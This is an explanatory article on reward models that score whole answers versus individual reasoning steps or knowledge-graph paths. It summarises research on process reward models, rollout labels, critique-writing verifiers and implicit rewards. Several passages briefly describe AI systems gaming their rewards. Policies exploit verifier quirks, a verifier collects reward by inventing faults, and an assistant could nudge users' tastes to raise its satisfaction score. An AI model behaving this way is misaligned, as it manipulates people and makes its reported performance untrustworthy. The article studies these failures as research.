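# Whether reward models can judge reasoning steps and knowledge-graph paths, and the evidence for step-level verifiers

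## What reward models score, and what counts as a reasoning step

A reward model is a trained program that gives a language model's output a numerical score for quality. Researchers call that language model the policy. During training, the policy learns from these scores. After training, a system can generate several answers to one question and use the scores to keep the best one. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two complete answers.

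Developers increasingly use reward models to score units smaller than a whole answer, such as single steps of a mathematical solution or paths through a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). Judging a whole answer is a different task from judging one step in it, and how far skill at one carries over to the other is an open empirical question. The evidence is hard to interpret without definitions, partly because papers use the same terms for different quantities.

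### Fitting a score to comparisons

The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. The model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that the judge prefers the first is

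P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2 on its own therefore means very little, and it doesn't mean the answer is "mostly right". Because every training pair holds two answers to the same prompt, the formula also doesn't determine how scores on different questions compare.

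To build the scorer, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. Training then lowers −log P for the choice the annotator made. If the annotator chose the response with score 2, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores closer together. The annotator gives only one mark per pair of responses, each of which may be hundreds of words long, and nobody records which sentence led to the choice.

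### One solution, three scorers

Suppose the question is: Maya buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note; how much change does she get? A policy writes:

1. The change is £20 minus the cost of the pens.
2. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14.
3. 20 − 14 = 8, so she gets £8.

The answer is right. Steps 2 and 3 are both wrong, and the errors cancel.

When a reward model is trained on preferences, the label on this solution depends on the solution it is compared with and on the annotator. A careful annotator would mark it as worse than an error-free solution, but a hurried one who looks only at the answer and the layout might not.

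An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, so its label here is "correct". In the version that Lambert treats as canonical, training copies that label onto every token of the solution, including the tokens of "4 × 3 = 14". This example therefore trains the ORM to score step 2 as correct, even though it is wrong. Over a large training set, though, bad arithmetic mostly leads to bad answers, so an ORM may still learn to give it low scores.

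A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In its training data, every step ends with a label, typically "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", and a wrong step is labelled "incorrect" whatever the final answer is. A PRM is one kind of step-level verifier. Other kinds include models that write a critique of each step and ordinary programs, such as calculators, that check a step.

These categories can overlap in practice. Some developers fit a Bradley-Terry model on pairs in which the "preferred" response is the one with the correct answer. Lambert classifies the result as a Bradley-Terry model rather than an ORM because the loss still compares two whole responses.

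### Where a step begins, and what makes it good

Most papers split a solution into steps at its blank lines, which is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found inconsistent breaks while preparing *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first error. Some solutions had a blank line after every small piece of reasoning, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. The researchers had a language model redo the breaks so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning, and they discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

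It can also be unclear whether a step is right or wrong. If step 3 had read "20 − 14 = 6", the subtraction would be correct but the solution would still be heading for a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the earliest error, and several later papers do the same.

A reasoning step can be "good" in at least three senses. The first is validity, which means the step follows from the question and the earlier steps and contains no mistake. Programs can often test this directly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methods guide, recommends checking arithmetic or running a proof checker wherever possible, rather than asking whether the reasoning looks plausible.

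A step may also be good because it makes success more likely. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define the reward for a step as the change in the probability of a correct final answer from just before the step to just after it. If the model would finish correctly 30% of the time before a step and 50% of the time after it, the step earns +0.20. This number depends on which model finishes the solution. A very strong model succeeds from almost any point and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so with either one nearly every step earns about zero. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, chosen so that its success rate varies with the steps. A step's validity does not depend on which model finishes the solution, so a step that states 4 × 3 = 14 is wrong in every case.

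Lastly, a step may be good in the sense that people like it, which is what preference data record. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example where this sense differs from the other two. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred short answers without backtracking to long answers with backtracking, though both were correct. Because the annotator was a model, the test is weaker evidence about human preferences, but much preference data now comes from models.

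The three meanings give different results in the pen problem. Suppose the policy has just written "4 × 3 = 14" and would usually go on to answer £6.

| Next step | Valid? | Chance of a correct final answer | Likely appeal to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maya pays with a £20 note." | Yes | Unchanged | Slight; it repeats the question |
| "20 − 14 = 8, so she gets £8." | No | Jumps from low to certain | High, if nobody checks the sum |
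| "Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, not 14." | Yes | Rises sharply | Perhaps low; it makes the answer longer and less sure |

On the progress measure, the second error is the best of the three continuations.

Papers mix these meanings. Two from May 2026 train what they call PRMs but interpret the score differently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the score as the probability that a step is correct, and notes that other papers mean something else. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats it as the probability that the solution so far will end in a correct answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups different meanings under one type, describing the standard PRM as predicting "correctness, plausibility, or progress".

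It matters whether step labels measure validity or usefulness. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, point out that researchers commonly train a PRM on labels of one kind and test it on the other. From published scores, they conclude that validity and usefulness are related but not interchangeable. Among PRMs built on the same base model, those trained on estimates of future success were clearly worse at finding invalid steps. Their own scheme adds two criteria, groundedness and coherence. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information supplied in the question, and coherent if its premises, including any numbers it uses, have already appeared.

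### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Shared entities connect the triples into a network. Wikidata is a large public example. *ProgRAG* (2025), a system for answering questions from knowledge graphs, defines a reasoning path as a chain of triples in which each triple starts at the entity where the previous one ended. Each triple in the path is one hop.

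Take a graph with three triples:

- (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, place of birth, Paris)
- (Marie Curie, place of work, Paris)

One example question is where Marie Curie's husband was born. The path that answers it has two hops, from Marie Curie to her husband, Pierre Curie, and from him to his birthplace, Paris. A one-hop path from Marie Curie to her place of work also ends at Paris. That link is in the graph and the fact is true, but where she worked has nothing to do with the question. The same one-hop path gives the wrong city for anyone who works somewhere other than their spouse's birthplace.

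Both of these are answer-reaching paths, meaning that they end at the correct answer whether or not they follow the reasoning the question calls for. Such paths are easy to find, because a program can search outward from the entity in the question and keep every path that reaches the known answer. Many systems train on all of these paths as if they were correct. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward on Path* that this fills the training data with spurious examples. One partial remedy in their method is to penalise a path for every wrong answer it also leads to. If the graph listed Warsaw as another of Marie Curie's places of work, the shortcut would return two cities, one of them wrong, and the penalty would apply. In the three-triple graph, the shortcut returns only Paris, so the penalty does not apply.

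Lee and Hockenmaier note that when a problem has a graph-like solution, one can treat a reasoning step as an edge between two entities. A step is then valid if it names the right relation and useful if it lies on the reference path. They doubt that this approach extends to commonsense reasoning or to mathematics much beyond word problems, which have no obvious graph to check against.

The comparison does let us describe the topology of a path or a reasoning chain, which is how its parts are connected, regardless of their content. Topology includes the order of the steps, which steps draw on which, and where the chain branches or loops back. The faulty pen solution has the same topology as a correct one, since step 3 draws on steps 1 and 2 in both. The two Curie paths differ in length, but neither has a gap.

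### How papers measure a judge

The most common test of a reward model is best-of-N accuracy. The policy generates N answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the accuracy is the share of questions for which the top-scoring answer is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, averages this accuracy over values of N from 8 to 128 on a set of 500 competition problems.

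A PRM returns many scores per answer, which then have to be combined. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for some models and takes the lowest for others. When scores are multiplied, the result depends on how the text is divided into steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while the same text divided into five steps at 0.95 each gives 0.77. Multiplying also assumes that each score applies only to its own step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that when each score instead estimates eventual success, the estimates overlap and using only the last one makes more sense.

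The usual metric for questions over knowledge graphs is Hit@1, the share of questions for which the system's top answer is correct. Papers differ in how they match answers. Gao and colleagues report Hit@1 alongside a looser measure, Hit, which gives credit if any correct answer appears among the predictions. The Curie shortcut gets full credit under both measures.

First-error F1 looks inside the solution. The judge reads a solution and either names the earliest wrong step or declares the whole thing sound. On flawed solutions it must name exactly the step that the annotators marked; on flawless ones it must flag nothing. The F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2ab / (a + b), so a judge with 90% on flawless solutions and 50% on flawed ones gets 64%, where a plain average would give 70%. A judge that never flags anything gets 100% and 0%, and an F1 of zero. (The usual F1 in machine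 learning combines precision and recall, which are different quantities.)

For a PRM, the result also depends on a threshold, the score below which a step is flagged. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the threshold that maximises F1 on the data used for fitting, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the one that works best on a single subset of problems. A small difference in F1 between two papers may be partly due to how the threshold was chosen.

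Two reward models can score almost the same on best-of-N but very differently on first-error F1. Zhang and colleagues compared an ORM and a PRM, each with 72 billion parameters. When choosing among eight answers, the ORM averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks and the PRM 69.3%. When the ORM scored each solution step by step, its first-error F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

Part of the explanation is that best-of-N leaves little room to differ. Majority voting among the eight answers already gave 66.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached only 74.7%. The larger part is that best-of-N checks only the final answer. Selecting the faulty pen solution counts as a success, so a PRM strict enough to reject it gains nothing and may lose the point. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs from other groups located the error in only 10% to 28% of solutions that had a right answer and a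 wrong step. Four of those PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Such models are meant to judge the process, but much of their selection depends on the answer.

How much this matters depends on how often solutions with correct answers contain wrong steps. Expert annotators for Zheng and colleagues (2024) found errors in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% on a set of competition problems, and 51.8% on the hardest set, drawn from olympiads. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such cases are extremely rare on a sample of the same competition problems, and attributes this to the difficulty of reaching a correct mathematical answer by invalid reasoning. The two findings are in tension, though part of the gap may arise because the 2024 solutions came from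 open models, some of them small. The 2026 paper does find a large mismatch when models compare two responses and explain their choice, a task that is easy to get right for bad reasons because it has only two possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response but gave a flawed explanation 26% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time.

### Three views and two questions

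Researchers disagree about where the score for a step should come from. Some hold that a model learns to find errors only from data that mark where the errors are, so a person or an automatic procedure must label every step. Others hold that labels on whole answers are enough, because a model trained on many outcomes or preferences already contains information about steps that one can extract. A third group checks each step against something outside the model, such as a knowledge graph or a proof checker, rather than relying on learned judgement alone.

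The dispute involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a reward model that compares whole answers well can also judge single steps. This doubt concerns models trained only on pairs of complete responses, since developers can also fit the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of steps, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe. The second is whether a model that judges text well can also judge paths in a graph, which must use links that exist and the relations that the question asks about. A reward model might reliably catch "4 × 3 = 14" and still give the Curie shortcut a high score, because every statement in it is true and it ends in the right city. A program that only checks whether each link exists in the graph would pass the shortcut too.

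## The case for labelling every step

Suppose a policy writes a ten-step solution to a hard problem and gets the answer wrong. An outcome label marks the whole solution "incorrect" without showing which step failed, so the reward model has to infer that from thousands of other solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that it is worst on hard problems, where most solutions contain a mistake somewhere and one more "incorrect" label adds little information. If one solution in twenty succeeds, an outcome label carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A label that identifies the first bad step among ten equally likely ones carries 3.3 bits.

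Outcome labels also reward errors that happen to lead to the right answer, like the two that cancel out in the pen problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a trained model. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly finds that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two. Its answer, 12, is right, so training on a final-answer check makes such reasoning more likely.

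Uesato and colleagues add an argument that applies beyond mathematics. An assistant rewarded for its users' total reported satisfaction could raise its score by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its own merits, the assistant gets nothing extra when a nudge later changes users' tastes. Uesato and colleagues did not test this in their experiments, and they list it among the motives that still lack evidence.

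### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the system gets wrong. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the reasoning on 200 correct-answer problems for each system.

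One policy learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process supervision. Another, trained with outcome supervision, started from five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own solutions whenever the final answer was right. Both chose answers by majority vote among 96 samples. Their final-answer errors were close, at 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for outcome supervision, but their reasoning errors were 11.4% and 19.8%. For anyone who cares only about answers, outcome supervision was more efficient, since it used at most four tokens of labelled text per question where imitation used hundreds. The reasoning figures are noisy, though, and the 11.4% could be as low as 4.8% if both annotators had to see a mistake or as high as 18.0% if one was enough.

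That result concerns how to train a policy. The difference between verifiers was much smaller. When an ORM chose among 96 solutions from the imitation-trained policy, final-answer error was 14.8% and reasoning error was 4.4%. With a PRM, they were 14.1% and 3.5%. The PRM was also not independent of the ORM. Annotators had marked the first major mistake in only 1,560 solutions, so the researchers made the PRM by training the finished ORM further on those labels.

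Uesato and colleagues also found that an ORM can learn a good deal about steps without any step labels, which complicates the case for collecting them. Their ORM's scores after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer. They warn against generalising from this result, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers, so the two kinds of label usually agree. In other subjects, bad behaviour may well improve the outcome.

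### PRM800K and the larger comparison

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems and collected far more labels. They took problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and had annotators label each step of solutions written by a GPT-4-based model as positive, neutral or negative. Under the annotators' instructions, a positive step was correct and made progress, while a neutral one was correct but got no closer to the answer. The labels therefore mix validity with usefulness. The PRM worked best when the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, which puts more weight on validity.

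Annotators knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step. After filtering, the PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers mostly showed annotators "convincing" failures, which are solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have missed a mistake in each of them, so labelling these solutions is more useful for training than labelling obvious mistakes. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer.

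Lightman and colleagues (2024) held out 500 problems for the test and sampled 1,860 solutions to each. In the conference version of the paper, they report that selecting solutions by PRM score solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for ORM score and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem.

The experiment can't show how much of that 5.8-point gap comes from the step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K and with no overlap. The ORM benefited from more data, and the PRM from carefully selected solutions. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have been no fairer, since nearly all of those solutions fail, and adding random solutions to PRM800K did not improve the ORM.

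To get a cleaner comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM in place of annotators. Some of the small models were trained on its labels for each step, some on its labels for whole solutions, and some on a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution labels came second, clearly ahead of those trained on final-answer checks.

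That ordering is more informative than the headline result because it separates the two objections to outcome labels. The large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, so using its verdicts on whole solutions as labels removes many of these lucky errors, and this alone helped. Adding the location of the mistake helped further. The weakness of this evidence is that all the better labels came from a PRM, and a small PRM may simply be well suited to copying a large one.

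In the small-model experiments, choosing convincing wrong solutions made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, so selection probably accounted for part of the gap between the large models. Lightman and colleagues think the same experiments also explain the near-tie of 2022. A little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step labels do better only as their number grows.

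Lightman and colleagues also tested the models on exams released after they had compiled the base model's training data. They used the AMC mathematics competitions and the Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which American school students take for university credit. With 100 candidates per question, choosing the answer with the PRM gave a correct result on 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The set is small, with subject counts that add up to 234 questions, although the paper's text gives 224. In calculus, the PRM's lead over majority voting, 86.7% to 80.0%, amounts to three questions out of 45. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement exams. Lightman and colleagues claim only that the PRM tolerates a modest shift in subject, and that limited claim seems right because these exams still consist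 largely of calculation.

### Step labels from rollouts

PRM800K took hundreds of thousands of human judgements to cover 12,000 problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation is becoming more expensive as reasoning gets longer, and that evaluators may themselves need a model's help near the limit of expert ability.

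Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a calculation that needs only the correct final answer to each problem. To label one step, a program does the following:

1. It cuts the solution off just after that step.
2. It has a language model, called the completer, finish the solution N times. Wang and colleagues used N = 8 for their training data.
3. It compares each final answer with the known correct one and counts the successes, c.
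4. It turns the count into a label. The hard label is 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is c / N.

In the problem of Maya's pens, the right answer is £8. Suppose the first step is "The change is £20 minus the cost of the pens", and six of the eight completions reach £8. The hard label is 1, which is right. The soft label is 6/8, or 0.75, which is harder to defend because the step is correct and the two failed completions result from errors in later steps.

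Now suppose the next step is "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14". If a single completion corrects the error, or makes a second error that cancels it, the hard label is 1 and the PRM learns to approve a false step. More completions make this more likely. If the completer recovers from the error one time in ten, the chance of at least one recovery is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight.

A sound step can also be wrongly labelled 0. If the completer succeeds only one time in five from that step, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that all eight completions fail and the step gets a 0. If the problem is too hard for the completer to solve from any step, every step gets a 0, however good it is.

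Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from their best completer were 86% accurate with four completions. Accuracy fell as they added more completions, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept improving with more completions, but a PRM trained on them was no better than one trained on hard labels, so the team used hard labels.

The method still worked well at scale by the paper's chosen measure. Math-Shepherd labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. With 256 candidates per problem from a 70-billion-parameter policy, its PRM reached 44.5% on the 500 held-out MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. Using the PRM as a training reward raised a 7-billion-parameter policy from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% for an ORM reward.

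Wang and colleagues' PRM even beat one trained on PRM800K. They suggest this was because their dataset was four times as large and its solutions resembled those of the open models under test, while PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4. Neither explanation concerns the quality of the labels.

### Which labels teach a model to find errors

That win over human labels was in best-of-N selection, and it disappears in a test of the individual steps within solutions. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team at Alibaba, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. As a judge, they prompted a 72-billion-parameter language model to check each step.

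| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | First-error F1 | F1 on the hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 44.3 |

Human labels gave by far the best F1, even though they were the smallest dataset. On best-of-8, the Qwen rollouts scored highest, but none of the four datasets matched the 66.2% of plain majority voting.

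The detailed results fit the two kinds of false label. On GSM8K, which is easy for the completers, the PRM trained on Qwen rollouts scored an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On the hardest problems, the same Qwen-rollout PRM flagged an error in 46% of the flawless solutions. This would be expected if its training data included sound steps labelled 0 because the completer could not finish the problem. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem. It passed 95% of the flawless solutions in the hardest set but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

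Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38% of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 4%. This directly tests the lucky-error argument, and it supports a narrower claim than "label every step", namely that labels help a model catch lucky errors if they judge the step itself. Rollout labels such as Math-Shepherd's come from final answers, so they can still reward a wrong step that leads to a right answer.

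The judge model and the Qwen rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels. PRM800K's advantage is harder to attribute to its labels, because it contains different solutions to different problems. Many of those solutions were chosen because they were wrong but convincing, and that selection may explain some of the advantage.

For their own PRMs, Zhang and colleagues combined two cheap sources of labels, rollouts and a judge model, and kept a solution only if both agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the rest was as useful for finding errors as the judge's labels on the full set. After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, a difference that noise had previously hidden. A larger run of this recipe produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM with an F1 of 73.5, 17 points higher than the same base model trained on PRM800K.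 It also scored 67.6% on best-of-8, beating majority voting. No person labelled steps for this PRM, so the evidence for step labels does not show that people have to write them.

Human annotation may still be worthwhile for difficult cases. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe ActPRM, a system that uses human annotators only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

On the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3, well below the 87.9 scored by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model they prompted to act as a judge. A PRM of that kind reads a solution once, while a reasoning model can redo the algebra before judging it.

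### Verifiers that write a critique first

A generative verifier writes out its checks before giving a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first tried open reasoning models as judges with no extra training, and the results were erratic. Changing a few words of the instruction could move F1 by 3 or 4 points. Some critiques repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and in others the model solved the problem itself instead of judging the given solution.

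A small amount of training mostly fixed this. Khalifa and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model critique solutions from PRM800K, and kept a critique only if it was reasonably short and its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which used about 8,000 step labels. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, beat an ordinary PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 available labels by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. It seems likely that the base model could already check mathematics and mainly needed to learn the format and when to stop. ThinkPRM needs little training but takes more compute to run, because it writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per solution.

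The verifier's training filter checks only whether a critique's verdicts match the human labels. A critique can call a step wrong for a bad reason and still pass, just as a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. Khalifa and colleagues concede that some spurious critiques may have got through.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) created training data without human labels or known answers. The researchers generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times. They took the majority verdict on each step, then kept one check per solution that agreed with the majority on every step. This produced about 63,000 training examples. On a sample of 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the voted labels matched theirs 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. However, voting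 cannot remove a mistake that the checker makes nearly every time.

A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, up from 63.9 with labels from single checks. When the checker was given the correct answer but checked only once, the score was 66.4. Surprisingly, providing the answer helped less than repeating the check. Rahman and colleagues say the checker relied too much on the answer, passing flawed steps in solutions that reached it and faulting sound steps in solutions that didn't. If so, outcome information can distort step labels even when a capable model reads each step. But the difference between the two methods is only 1.1 points, which is weak evidence.

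Writing critiques did not help this PRM find errors. The version that explained each verdict scored 65.7, slightly below the version that gave only verdicts. But it was the better reward for training. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the verdict-only PRM and 43.9% for a reward based on matching the known answer. The reward was the verifier's final yes or no on the whole solution, given after it had judged the steps. The gain shows that checking steps can lead to a better overall verdict, but not whether rewarding the policy for each step would help. Rahman and colleagues also had to deal with policies that exploited the verifier.

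The problem of the spurious critique gets its most thorough treatment from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, who trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so somebody has to judge the reasoning. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier writes a list of the faults it sees and then gives a score. If its score is s′ and the expert's is s, its reward is

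R = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the output has the right format. These labels apply to whole proofs, so on paper this is closer to outcome supervision than to PRM800K. Shao and colleagues soon saw the weakness. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third lemma is false. A verifier that complains about an imaginary sign error and awards 0 collects the full reward.

They responded by asking the experts to grade the critiques as well, on whether each alleged fault exists and whether it justifies the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. An invented fault now lowers the verifier's reward even if the verifier scores the proof correctly. Average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier graded the critiques, and the verifier had been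 trained to score well with it, so the rise is weaker evidence of better critiques than it looks.

The arrangement also let them phase out the experts. For each new proof, the system wrote many critiques and used the meta-verifier to check the reported faults. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or a 1 if no critique was confirmed. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

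Shao and colleagues then used the verifier as the reward for a model that writes proofs, and trained that model to critique its own work to the same standard. Mathematicians graded its best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, since the system started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

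The meta-verifier is more relevant to the dispute over labels than the medals are. Training on a score for the whole proof taught the verifier to predict scores, but the researchers had to supervise its fault-finding directly to make it report real faults. This is a new form of the argument for step labels, in which experts check a claim about where the error is instead of marking every line.

In 2026 researchers took step-level verifiers in other directions. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a critique-writing PRM for systems that look up documents as they reason. A step in such a system can be logically valid and still misreport what a document contains, so the verifier checks both the logic and the accuracy of the report. Other researchers take the labels from formal verification tools, which are programs that check logic mechanically. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe one such project, FOVER,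 which uses the provers Z3 and Isabelle to mark errors.

Better labels do not answer every objection to PRMs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned PRM can be gamed and is hard to inspect, two problems that automatic answer-checking had removed for whole solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better.

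## The case that outcome or preference labels are enough

To predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, a reward model has to detect mistakes along the way, so it may learn to judge steps without step labels. Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022, when the scores from their outcome-supervised reward model matched human step labels more often than the outcome labels used in training. Supporters of this view also doubt that step labels are as well defined as they look. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a wrong step can help a model reach the right answer by ruling out a dead end, so it is questionable to label that step "incorrect".

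The simplest argument comes from regression. Suppose developers train a model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer will be right, and penalise the squared error. If 30% of the solutions that share a certain opening end correctly, the prediction with the smallest error for that opening is 0.30. A perfectly trained scorer therefore gives the chance of success from each point, which *AutoPSV* (2024) states as a theorem. The method then uses the relative change in this score between steps to decide where the first error is. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues list several related methods, including FreePRM, which estimates step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

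### Deriving a step score from two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from a model that has only ever trained on complete responses. Their method needs two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed, while the other trains on outcome or preference labels. The reward for a whole response y is

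r(y) = β log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

Here p(y) and p₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, respectively, give to the response, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is positive if training made the response more likely. Developers can fit the reward to pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry formula, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They can also use a cross-entropy loss, which treats r(y) as the log odds that the answer is correct.

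A language model writes in order, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

r(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where rₜ = β log [ p(step t | earlier steps) / p₀(step t | earlier steps) ]

The term rₜ is the implicit process reward for step t. Yuan and colleagues print it as a sum over two neighbouring steps, but by their definitions it should include only step t's term. They set β to 0.05, so a step whose probability doubles in training scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, and one whose probability halves scores about −0.035.

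Now add up the scores of the first t steps and call the running sum qₜ. If s stands for those t steps, then qₜ = β log [ p(s) / p₀(s) ]. Four lines connect this number to the final reward:

1. Undoing the logarithm in the definition of the reward gives exp(r(y)/β) = p(y) / p₀(y).
2. If z is the rest of the response after s, the ratio splits in two: p(y) / p₀(y) = [ p(s) / p₀(s) ] × [ p(z | s) / p₀(z | s) ].
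3. Let the reference model continue from s in every possible way, and average the ratio over those continuations. The first factor never changes. The average of the second is the sum over z of p₀(z | s) × p(z | s) / p₀(z | s). The p₀ terms cancel and leave the sum of p(z | s), which is 1 because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1.
4. The average of exp(r(y)/β) is therefore p(s) / p₀(s). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the running sum:

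qₜ = β log ( average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's continuations of s )

Yuan and colleagues prove the same thing one token at a time, working back from the end of the response.

The right-hand side is a "soft" average of the final reward that gives more weight to high values. If β = 1 and the final reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the soft average is log((e + 1)/2), or about 0.62. As β grows, the soft average approaches the ordinary one, and as β shrinks, it approaches the maximum.

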